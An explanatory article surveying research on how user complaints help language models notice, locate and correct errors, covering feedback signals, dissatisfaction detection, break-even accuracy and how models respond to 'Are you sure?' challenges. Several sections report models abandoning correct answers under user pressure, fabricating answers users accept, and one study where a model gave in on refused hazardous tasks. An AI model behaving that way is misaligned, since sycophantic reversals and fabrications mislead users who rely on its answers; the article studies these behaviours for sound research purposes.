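# User feedback as a signal for revising language model answers and locating their errors

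## Noticing, locating and correcting an error in a model's answer

A language model can check its own answers for errors, but this relies on the same model that made the mistake. A user who objects to an answer provides evidence from outside the model that something is wrong. A complaint is any sign from a user, stated or implied, that an answer did not satisfy them, such as "no, that's wrong" or the same question asked again in other words.

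Fixing a wrong answer involves noticing that there is an error, finding where it is, and correcting it. How much a user's complaint helps depends on how much of this work it leaves undone. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines the three tasks formally for mathematics problems. For a problem P with true answer A*, and a solution S with steps s₁ to sₙ and final answer A, detection means predicting from P and S whether S is correct. Localisation means identifying k, the step where the first error occurs in an incorrect S. Correction means producing a new solution S′ whose answer matches A*, with or without knowing k.

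A model can correct an answer without finding the error, simply by solving the problem again. Li's tests on school arithmetic suggest that this happens. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet it fixed 29% of them when the prompt asked it to check and correct its work. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% and fixed 27%. Both models are small and long out of date, so the percentages are little guide to current systems, but they show that a model that notices more of its errors doesn't necessarily correct more of them.

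Li's definitions assume numbered steps and a single right answer. Many requests to chatbots involve neither, and the error may then be in a paragraph or the tone, or may be an omission. Error localisation therefore covers finding which part of an answer, or which step that led to it, contains the error. In a long chain of steps, one mistake often makes several later steps wrong, and the decisive error is the earliest one that caused the final failure.

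### The database example

Suppose a user asks a model how to clear inactive accounts from a database, and the model gives eight steps, of which only the sixth is wrong. That step uses the command `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every account, including active ones. In SQL, the standard language for working with databases, a delete command without a condition removes all rows from the table. The correct command is `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`.

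The faulty command comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). The paper's experiments planted errors of this kind by having a model remove an essential detail from a good answer and smooth over the surrounding text to hide the gap. The same model then wrote simulated user feedback at three levels: that the answer is wrong, what the problem is, and how to fix it. The database user's possible replies follow the same three levels.

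| The user's reply | Noticing | Locating | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong" | Yes | No | No |
| "That would delete accounts I need" | Yes | In part | No |
| "Add the condition status = 'inactive'" | Yes | By implication | Yes |

"That's wrong" is a bare complaint because it doesn't identify the error or where it occurs. The error could be in any of the eight steps, or the user may be objecting to something else, such as a command that their brand of database does not accept.

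The other two replies are specific feedback, which identifies the problem, its location or the correction. "That would delete accounts I need" describes a consequence, so the model has to infer which step would cause it. This is easy when only one step deletes anything, but harder in a script where several commands use the same table. The reply also leaves the correction open, since the model could restrict the command by status or by date of last login, or archive the accounts instead. "Add the condition status = 'inactive'" gives the correction, and the model can infer the location because only one command lacks the condition. A user could also say "step six is wrong", which gives the location but not what is wrong with it.

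Studies of human conversation draw similar distinctions. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) separates starting a repair from completing it and observes that one person can start a repair and another complete it. It calls whatever the repair addresses the trouble source. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) used recordings of informal talk in 12 languages and found the same three ways of starting a repair in all of them. "Huh?" signals trouble without locating it, "Who?" identifies the part that caused it, and "She had a boy?" offers an interpretation for the other speaker to confirm. People tend to choose the most specific form they can, which spares the other person work, and they use "Huh?" mostly when noise, overlapping speech or another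 activity interfered.

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, applied this scale to chatbots. They had five models answer mathematics questions, then challenged each answer with "Are you sure?", with "Are you sure that X is correct?" and with "Shouldn't it be Y?". The comparison with human repair is imperfect, because a person who hears "Huh?" usually knows what they meant and can say it again, but repeating an answer doesn't correct a model's factual error. The second challenge also names only the final answer, so it doesn't identify the faulty step that led to it.

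### Who can perform each task

The user need not be the one who notices, locates or corrects an error. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems that revise model output and divides the process into an initial response, feedback on it, and refinement. The feedback may come from the model itself, another model, a human, or a tool such as a code interpreter, a proof assistant or a search engine. The feedback stage includes both noticing and locating an error, which is convenient for describing software but obscures the difference between finding that an answer is wrong and finding which step is wrong.

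In the database example, a test that runs the eight steps on a copy of the data and then counts the active accounts would detect the failure. A rule that flags any delete command without a condition would both detect and locate it. Neither could correct it, because the command doesn't show which accounts the user wanted to remove. For other errors, a tool can do all three, as when a calculator replaces a wrong sum.

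A model can also locate errors in its own answer. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the researchers turned a model's reasoning into a numbered list. They then used a single question to have the model both notice and locate an error, asking for the number of the first step with a critical error, or 0 if it found none.

Noticing, locating and correcting an error can also be divided among several parties. The experiment in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used solutions already known to be wrong. A separate detector model marked the most suspect stretches of text, and GPT-4o mini then tried again. It corrected 16.9% of the solutions when told only that the answer was wrong, and 19.9% when also given the marked stretches. The first figure corresponds to feedback from a user who says only that an answer is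 wrong and is always right about that. The gain from the marks is small, though the detector was imperfect and the correcting model was weak. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) had earlier found that the models of its time could not reliably find mistakes in reasoning, but could correct their output when the researchers told them where the mistake was.

### Working without an answer key

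Experiments like these can start with wrong answers because the researchers know the right ones, but a deployed model normally has no answer key. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that a key can make a correction method look much better than it is. Earlier studies had reported that models improved by reviewing their own answers, but those studies compared each answer with the true one and stopped the review as soon as the two matched, which kept the model from changing right answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review without it. Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who already has the true answer has little reason to ask the model.

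A complaint fills part of this gap, but users make mistakes too. The database user might say "that's wrong" about a correct command. A system that acts on complaints therefore needs a trigger, the rule that decides whether a signal causes the model to produce a new answer, and this rule will sometimes make the model revise an answer that was already right. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after a challenge, and the cave rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. A test that includes only wrong answers, like the one with the marked stretches, can measure the correction rate but not the cave rate.

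Once the trigger fires, the model can regenerate the answer or revise it. Regeneration produces a new answer from the original request alone. In the database example, a second attempt may well include the missing condition, but it may also introduce an error into one of the seven steps that were correct. Revision produces a new answer from the request, the old answer and any feedback. It can leave the correct steps unchanged, but it puts the faulty text back into the model's input.

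In self-critique, a model looks for errors in its own answer without outside information. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction. The term "self-correction" alone is ambiguous, because Kamoi and colleagues also apply it to systems that use search engines or test results. Success with a test result is not evidence that a model can find its errors unaided.

### Voice assistants and early chatbots

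Companies were collecting complaints from their users before chatbots ran on large language models. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Amazon built for its voice assistant Alexa. When Alexa misheard a request as "play maj and dragons" and found no such artist, some users gave up and others tried again with "play imagine dragons". The system analysed three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next. It counted a session as a failure if the user cut Alexa off with a word like "stop", or gave up after Alexa had failed to handle the request. Every other session counted as a success.

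The system learned from these sessions which rewordings tended to make a failed request succeed. For a request a and a possible rewrite b, it multiplied the chance that users who began with a went on to b by the chance that b then succeeded. It replaced a with b only if the product was higher than a's own chance of success. In live tests, the rewrites cut the rate of defective responses by more than 30%.

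With this method, users noticed and corrected the errors themselves, and nobody had to locate them, because the rewrite worked whether the fault lay in the speech recognition, the interpretation of the words or the user's own phrasing. Later users who made the same request benefited. A characteristic failure of the method was to treat a user's next request as a correction when it was not. For example, it learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for Carter Four, because users who could not get Carter Five had settled for Carter Four.

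Park, Li and colleagues (2020), also at Amazon, used separate models to detect errors and correct them in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*. Signs of dissatisfaction, such as an interruption, showed what to fix, and a successful rephrasing showed how. They also located errors in a rough way. They wanted to improve the component that interprets the words of a request, so they trained the detection model on the same inputs that this component receives. If those inputs were enough to predict the user's dissatisfaction, the component probably had enough information to do better. In a comparison on 2,000 requests, the updated component's interpretation was better 367 times and worse 196 times, with most of the rest tied.

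Both Amazon systems inferred the correction from behaviour, whereas the chatbot in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment: Feed Yourself, Chatbot!* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) asked for it. During small talk, the bot estimated how satisfied its partner was, and when the estimate fell below a threshold it replied "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" In a sample of 200 answers to this question, about half were lines the bot could have used word for word, and the rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options.

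A classifier that read the conversation, including the user's latest message, detected dissatisfaction with an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect). A method based on the bot's own uncertainty about what to say scored 0.56, and it did so by flagging dissatisfaction almost every time. Hancock and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a mistake is easier to recognise once made than to avoid. The user who supplied a better reply did not benefit from it, because the bot stored the reply for later training, cleared its memory of the conversation and asked for a new topic.

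Three years later Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, had people do all three tasks on a form. Their chatbots searched the internet before replying. After each turn a crowdworker marked the reply as satisfactory or not and described any problem. The worker then chose the part at fault (the search query, the use of the search results, or something else) and supplied a better query, the relevant passage or a better reply. This time the conversation continued with the correction in place. Training on feedback about particular components improved the chatbots more than training on feedback about the final reply alone, which suggests that knowing where a fault lies is useful in itself.

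Crowdworkers fill in such forms because it is their job, but ordinary users have no such reason, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking them directly can be disruptive. The paper instead uses logs of real conversations with chatbots, and separates the polarity of a user's reaction (whether it is favourable) from its content, such as a wish for clarification. In such logs, complaints are unprompted and unlabelled, and mixed in with whatever else the user says.

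## What shows that a user is dissatisfied

Most chatbots have buttons for rating an answer, but few people press them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). The 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages but gave a thumbs up or thumbs down only about 200 times (0.6% of turns). *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such feedback. It also cites earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied.

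Users give explicit signals through controls made for the purpose, such as the thumbs-down and regenerate buttons. Implicit signals come from what the user writes or does next. Liu and colleagues sort the implicit complaints in chat logs into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, points out an error without correcting it, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something the answer left out. Other implicit signals come from the user's behaviour, such as the interruptions and abandoned requests that the Alexa systems relied on. The user of a text chatbot may also edit an answer before using it. All of these signals can have causes other than an error.

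| Signal | Example | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | The user presses the button | The answer was slow or its tone was unwelcome |
| Regenerate button | The user presses the button | The user wants a second version to compare |
| Rephrasing | "I meant the old accounts" | The first request was unclear |
| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong" | The user is mistaken |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, use the other table" | The correction is wrong, or it is a new requirement |
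| Asking for what was missing | "Could you label the y-axis?" | The user had not thought of it before |
| Editing | The user rewrites the opening of a draft email | The user has a personal style and liked the rest |
| Abandoning | The user sends nothing more | The user has what they needed |

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes students' complaints to ChatGPT, some of which contain little information. "thats still wrong" offers no correction, while "thats wrong its A" supplies an answer. Another student cited a friend's score of 84 out of 100 as evidence. Messages like these were among the strongest signs that a student would stop using the chatbot, but they don't establish that ChatGPT was wrong.

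Liu and colleagues tested two other explanations for complaints, using two collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out and compare models, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The first explanation was that users' requests were unclear. Requests that led to complaints were slightly lower in quality than a random sample in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. The second was that the model refused to answer. Refusals explained even less, since they made up under 3% of responses in both collections and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

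### How often users complain

Liu and colleagues measured how common feedback is by reading 109 conversations and labelling every user message after the first. They dropped one conversation because of a labelling error. The table gives the share of messages that contained feedback on the previous answer, including praise, which was rare.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
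| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These rates are much higher than the rate at which answers disappoint people. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, so they were likely to contain feedback. Users who are happy with the first answer also tend to leave, so the conversations that continue are disproportionately ones where the answer still needs fixing. This fits the Google logs, where conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns and neutral ones about 4.

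Larger samples give lower figures. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label 148,715 WildChat conversations in which the user wrote more than once. GPT-4 flagged dissatisfaction in 4.4% of messages and 9.1% of conversations. These figures are lower partly because GPT-4 missed many cases. Experts also labelled 50 of the conversations, and the published accuracy figures imply that they saw dissatisfaction in about 30% of the messages, though these conversations were more than twice as long as the average. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in how each team distinguished complaints from ordinary follow-ups. Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of messages from Google's developers and positive sentiment in about 1%.

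Shi and colleagues also asked why users were dissatisfied. They adapted nine categories from earlier research, and the experts used them to classify the complaints in the 50 conversations.

| Category | What the user does | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Asks for a revised answer, or keeps asking similar questions | 50.4% |
| Factual error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | 18.6% |
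| Negative feedback | Expresses annoyance, frustration or anger | 9.6% |
| Style | Wants a different format, tone or length | 7.0% |
| Insufficient detail | Wants more specific or useful information | 5.5% |
| Unrealistic expectation | Does not accept what the model is unable to do | 4.8% |
| Ignored | Implies that the answer missed the request | 3.9% |
| No engagement | Does not respond to the model's questions or suggestions | 0.2% |
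| Lower quality | Finds the service worse than before, or worse than other tools | None |

Fewer than one complaint in five pointed out a factual mistake. The share caused by errors could be higher, because the largest category is based on what the user asked for, not why. A user might ask for a revised answer because a figure is wrong or because the answer is too long for the page.

### Detecting dissatisfaction in text

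On the 50 conversations that experts labelled, 83.3% of GPT-4's flags were correct (its precision), but it caught only 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages (its recall). People find the task hard too. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 for satisfaction but only 0.54 for dissatisfaction.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and asked it to label each user message. It identified feedback with 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. About 83% of the messages counted in the table of their conversations contained feedback, so a program that flagged every message would have had higher precision and missed nothing. GPT-4o-mini's recall was higher, at 69.2%, on short excerpts that always ended with feedback.

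In the Google study, Gemini 1.5 Flash often misread pasted error messages as negative sentiment, so Nam and colleagues separated the developer's own words from the error log and scored only the developer's words. The labels then matched the researchers' own in 85% of negative cases, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones.

All three models are now old, but newer models would still face the problem that the people who judged these messages were reading someone else's conversation, and a dissatisfied user may not sound dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using conversations in which ChatGPT's users had themselves marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The data contained 107 English dialogues with 824 user messages. A message counted as dissatisfied if it came straight after a marked answer, as 147 messages (17.8%) did.

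Accuracy would be misleading here because only 17.8% of the messages were dissatisfied, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 82.2% of the time. Saito and colleagues used average precision instead. Sorting the messages by the detector's score puts the most likely complaints first, and precision and recall can be calculated for the messages down to any point in the list. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall (the area under a graph of precision against recall). A perfect ordering scores 100%, and a random one scores about 17.8%, because any stretch of a shuffled list contains about that share of dissatisfied messages.

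The researchers tried four inputs to see where the evidence of dissatisfaction was, and compared classifiers with anomaly detectors. The classifiers sorted messages into dissatisfied and not dissatisfied. They included small models trained on the data and GPT-5.1, which received only instructions and at most two examples. The anomaly detectors turned each text into a list of numbers and looked for texts that were unlike the others. The table shows the average precision of three of the twelve methods. The chance level is 17.8%.

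| Input | BERT-small (trained classifier) | GPT-5.1 (no examples) | Local outlier factor (anomaly detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer only | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| User's next message only | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Answer and next message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| User's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

The best result was therefore only about 15 points above chance. BERT-small, a tiny model by current standards, did almost as well when given only ChatGPT's answer as when given the user's reaction to it, so it may have partly learned which kinds of answer disappoint people rather than how disappointed people write. GPT-5.1 did worse when it saw the answer as well as the message, apparently because it mistook changes of subject for complaints. In one case, ChatGPT had explained how to write a search function and the user replied with just the name of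 another function, which GPT-5.1 wrongly classified as dissatisfaction.

The anomaly detector gained the most from the user's previous message, rising from 20.0% to 32.8%. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then wrote "SHORTER". That word is ambiguous alone, but after the request it shows that the user found the bio too long. Saito and colleagues compared 30 dissatisfied messages that were easier to detect with the previous message and 24 that scored high with or without it. The first group averaged 10.4 words and the second 27.6, so the shorter messages probably contained too little evidence on their own.

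Users in the first group also changed their writing style more between the two messages. On a measure where 1 means an identical style, their messages averaged 0.74, compared with 0.93 for the second group. This clue fails when dissatisfied users repeat themselves. One dissatisfied user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then "5 more", and the two messages were so alike that the anomaly detector gave the second a low score.

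The advantage of the previous message did not appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but those samples had only 6 to 26 dialogues each, too few to tell whether the difference between languages was due to chance. The English results are also uncertain, because messages from one dialogue could appear in both the training and the test data. The sample also included nearly identical messages that one user had marked as dissatisfied and another had not, which limits how accurate any detector could be from the text alone.

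Other behaviour may fill some of the gap. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, by webcam, the eye movements of 59 paid participants as they read chatbot answers. With this information, a program correctly picked the participant's preferred answer from a pair 64% of the time, against 55% for a program that saw only the text. Mouse movements contributed more than eye movements, especially for long answers that required scrolling. However, preferring one answer doesn't mean the other was wrong.

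### Dissatisfaction is not the same as error

An answer can be right or wrong, and the user can like or dislike it, so there are four cases. Suppose the answer in the database example contains the command that deletes every account. If the user notices the command and objects, the answer is wrong and disliked, and the complaint is good evidence of an error. If the user sees eight tidy steps and says thank you, the answer is wrong but liked.

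Now suppose the command has the right condition. The user may still complain, perhaps because they expected the table to be empty afterwards and don't understand why some accounts remain. If the user is content, the answer needs no change. The user's reaction alone doesn't show whether the answer is right, since users can like or dislike both right and wrong answers.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that people can like an answer even when they suspect it is wrong. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write true and deliberately false answers to the same questions, on subjects such as health and law. The 599 participants each rated 18 responses, which in most groups included some refusals to answer. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but they were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals.

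Users may rate a confident false answer above a refusal, although refusing is often the right response when a model cannot answer correctly. Giving a reason for refusing made participants more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The participants had no stake in the answers, so someone who needed a correct dose or a legal deadline might judge a false answer more harshly than they did.

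Praise can be misleading for other reasons. Liu and colleagues found that some of the praise in LMSYS came from users who had got a model to comply with a harmful request and wanted it to continue. A user can also correct an answer without being dissatisfied with it. In the study by Saito and colleagues, a Japanese user asked about a television drama and got an answer about repeats. The user replied that they meant the drama now on air, but did not mark the answer as dissatisfying.

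Users also change their minds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The later message looks like a correction, but the recipe met the original request. The model should give this user a vegan version, but training it to treat the first recipe as a mistake might lead it to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

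Don-Yehiya and colleagues used one model to extract complaints from real conversations and another, Gemini 3 Flash, to label whether each should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It labeled 47.9% as applying to everyone. A person who checked 165 of these labels agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. By this measure, about half of the complaints concerned one user's needs or tastes, or contained nothing that a model could act on for others. These complaints could still be good reasons to revise that user's answer.

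### Errors that draw no complaint

An answer may be wrong even if the user doesn't complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no open sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed.

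The most common pattern was the walkaway, in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation. The silent mismatch and the confidence trap were also common. In a silent mismatch, the answer serves a different goal from the user's but looks plausible enough to go unchallenged. In a confidence trap, the user accepts a confident wrong answer. Visible failures were most closely associated with software development, where users often have the expertise to spot a mistake.

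The figure of 79% overstates how often people overlook errors, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, and those users may have noticed the problem and left. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures drew no open sign of dissatisfaction. The figures also depend on the judgement of a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations when they worked from the same summary of warning signs, and on 86% when each read the conversations directly. Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, and Potts and Sudhof do not report how often human experts agreed with the models.

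They also sent 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is strong evidence that answers have improved. The great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is weak evidence about users, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers and so could not object.

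Nahar and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which users asked an AI-generated character questions. The character made up answers to 52% of the questions that had no answer, and users accepted these made-up answers more than half of the time.

Some users notice far more of a model's failures than others do. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sorted about 21,000 WildChat conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the model. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users', partly because the skilled users set harder tasks. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Some of this difference comes from the method, because the model that rated each user's skill read the same conversation and counted challenging or refining an answer as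 a sign of skill. The difference still suggests that complaints come mostly from people who already check the model's answers, and that a lack of complaints is least reassuring when the users are beginners.

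## When a complaint should trigger a new answer

Revising answers after complaints corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong. Whether the corrections outnumber the new errors depends on how the model responds to a challenge and how many of its original answers were right.

### The break-even rule

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines these in one equation. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, c the correction rate and k the cave rate. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, and a share c of them become right, which adds (1 − a)c to accuracy. Right answers make up a of the total, and a share k of them become wrong, which subtracts ak. The change in accuracy is therefore

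(1 − a)c − ak

A challenge helps when this is above zero. Rearranging gives a < c/(c + k), and Lee calls c/(c + k) the break-even accuracy.

For example, suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers when challenged and abandons 10% of its right ones, so its break-even accuracy is 75%. On a hard test where it gets 60 of 100 questions right, challenging every answer fixes 12 and spoils 6. On an easy test where it gets 90 right, challenging every answer fixes 3 and spoils 9. The rates are the same on both tests, but the easy test has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

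In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) derives the same equation for models that revise their answers without user feedback, and notes that it matters most for strong models. If a model is 95% accurate, a challenge raises its accuracy only when the correction rate is more than 19 times the cave rate. Zhang tested 29 open models on three benchmarks. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

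### How much the model can write before answering again

Lee measured both rates in four small open models, three from the Qwen3 family and OLMo-2 7B (4B or 7B in a name means 4 or 7 billion parameters). The questions had four options each and came from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The model first had to choose a letter. The user then wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the letter was right. The model wrote a reply of limited length and chose a final letter. Lee read both letters from the probabilities the model gave the four options, because programs that search a reply for the answer often pick up an option the model only mentioned.

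The limit on the reply, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), made a large difference.

| Model and test | Reply limit | Accuracy before | Correction rate | Cave rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76.1% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | 62.6% | −2.6 |
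| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | 77.4% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | 85.5% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 93.2% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | 63.1% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74.2% | −1.2 |

When Qwen3-4B was allowed 1,024 tokens, its median reply was 396 tokens long, so a 96-token limit usually cut it off before it finished working. Across the paired runs, longer replies raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 points and changed the cave rate much less. Lee concludes that short limits mostly hide self-correction. All three Qwen3 gains with long replies were too large to be chance, but only Qwen3-8B had a short-reply loss that was too large to be chance.

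OLMo-2 lost accuracy on ARC even with long replies, because it started above its break-even accuracy. The loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from −4.8 to +2.4 points. Qwen3-4B started even higher on ARC but gained accuracy, because it abandoned so few right answers. On MMLU, 80% of OLMo-2's replies began with an apology or concession, but it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers, so counting apologies would greatly overstate how often it abandons them.

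The gains Lee reported probably overstate how much a challenge improves a chatbot's answers. The models chose their first letter without any reasoning, so they could first work through the question when they replied to the user. Part of the improvement may come from that reasoning, and Lee did not test how much the models would have gained from reasoning without a challenge. A chatbot that reasons before its first answer would have less to gain from a challenge.

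### "Are you sure?" in other experiments

The best-known early test, the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), found that challenging models' answers only did harm. It covered ten models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They changed 46% of their answers when challenged, and accuracy fell by about 17 points on average. All ten changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but accuracy still fell because they had more right answers to begin with and a changed wrong answer could still be wrong. Accuracy fell by 22.9 points when the challenge was "I don't think so, are you sure?" but by 7.2 when it was "Are you absolutely certain about that?" The replies averaged 67 words, which leaves little room for reasoning. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

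More recent work on small models also found that objections did more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then objected in one of four styles, such as plain doubt or an emotional appeal. The models changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers to wrong ones, and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. At those rates, objections would raise overall accuracy only if the models started below about 23% and 25%, roughly half of what they scored when the researchers screened the questions.

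Question type may explain part of the difference from Lee's results. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that rules out a wrong option and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time, but a guess at an open trivia question will almost always be wrong. Reasoning is also little help on a trivia question if the model never learned the fact.

The effect of a challenge also depends on model size. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, repeated the test on eight models with up to 14B parameters. The smallest Qwen model abandoned right answers five times as often as it corrected wrong ones, while Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 18.3% of its right answers and corrected 19.4% of its wrong ones. Aamir and Bin Adil call a challenge at this size roughly neutral, but equal rates leave accuracy unchanged only when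 half of the original answers are right. Qwen2.5-7B got at least 345 of the 568 questions right (61%), and at that level the equation gives a drop in accuracy of about 3.5 points.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, report enough detail to apply the rule to large commercial models. They asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, "You are wrong!" The table gives how many wrong answers the models corrected, how many right answers they lost, and the break-even accuracy these numbers imply.

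| Model | Accuracy before | "Are you sure?" | Break-even | "You are wrong!" | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 7 corrected, 2 lost | 95% | 11 corrected, 14 lost | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 10 corrected, 9 lost | 68% | 11 corrected, 93 lost | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 6 corrected, 72 lost | 14% | 11 corrected, 30 lost | 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 12 corrected, 6 lost | 53% | 18 corrected, 14 lost | 42% |

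GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers after a mild question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held steady when asked if it was sure, but abandoned 71% of its right answers after a flat contradiction. How often a model abandons right answers therefore depends on how the complaint is worded, and a system that rewords a complaint before passing it on may get a different result. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple objections led models to correct the most wrong answers, while objections with citations led them to abandon the most right ones.

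Newer models still differ widely in how they respond to objections. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models and compared each reply to an objection with a repeat of the same conversation without the objection. This control is needed because a model may change its answer when simply asked again, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did up to 26% of the time on long arithmetic problems.

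Six of the models also traced two counters through a program and said which side of a threshold one of them ended on. Each problem had only two possible answers, so switching from a wrong answer gave the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated the opposite answer and by 65 when the user mildly disputed the model's answer. It showed its working in 15% of replies when there was no objection and in 70–91% under most of the polite objections, and the replies with working usually ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any working, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

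Other recent tests provide similar but less direct evidence. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) gave models a second attempt at classifying 35 astronomical observations. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many of its errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones, while GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and had a net gain of one correct answer. In *SayDo* (2026), users pressed models to carry out hazardous tasks that the models had refused. The GPT models never gave in across 1,131 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 often did, but maintaining a refusal is different from maintaining a factual answer.

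### Using the complaint as evidence

These experiments challenged answers whether they were right or wrong, but real users are more likely to object to a wrong answer. The relevant accuracy is therefore the probability that an answer is right given that the user complained about it. If users complain about a share w of wrong answers and a share r of right ones, this probability is

a′ = ar / (ar + (1 − a)w)

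and a new answer helps when a′, instead of a, is below c/(c + k).

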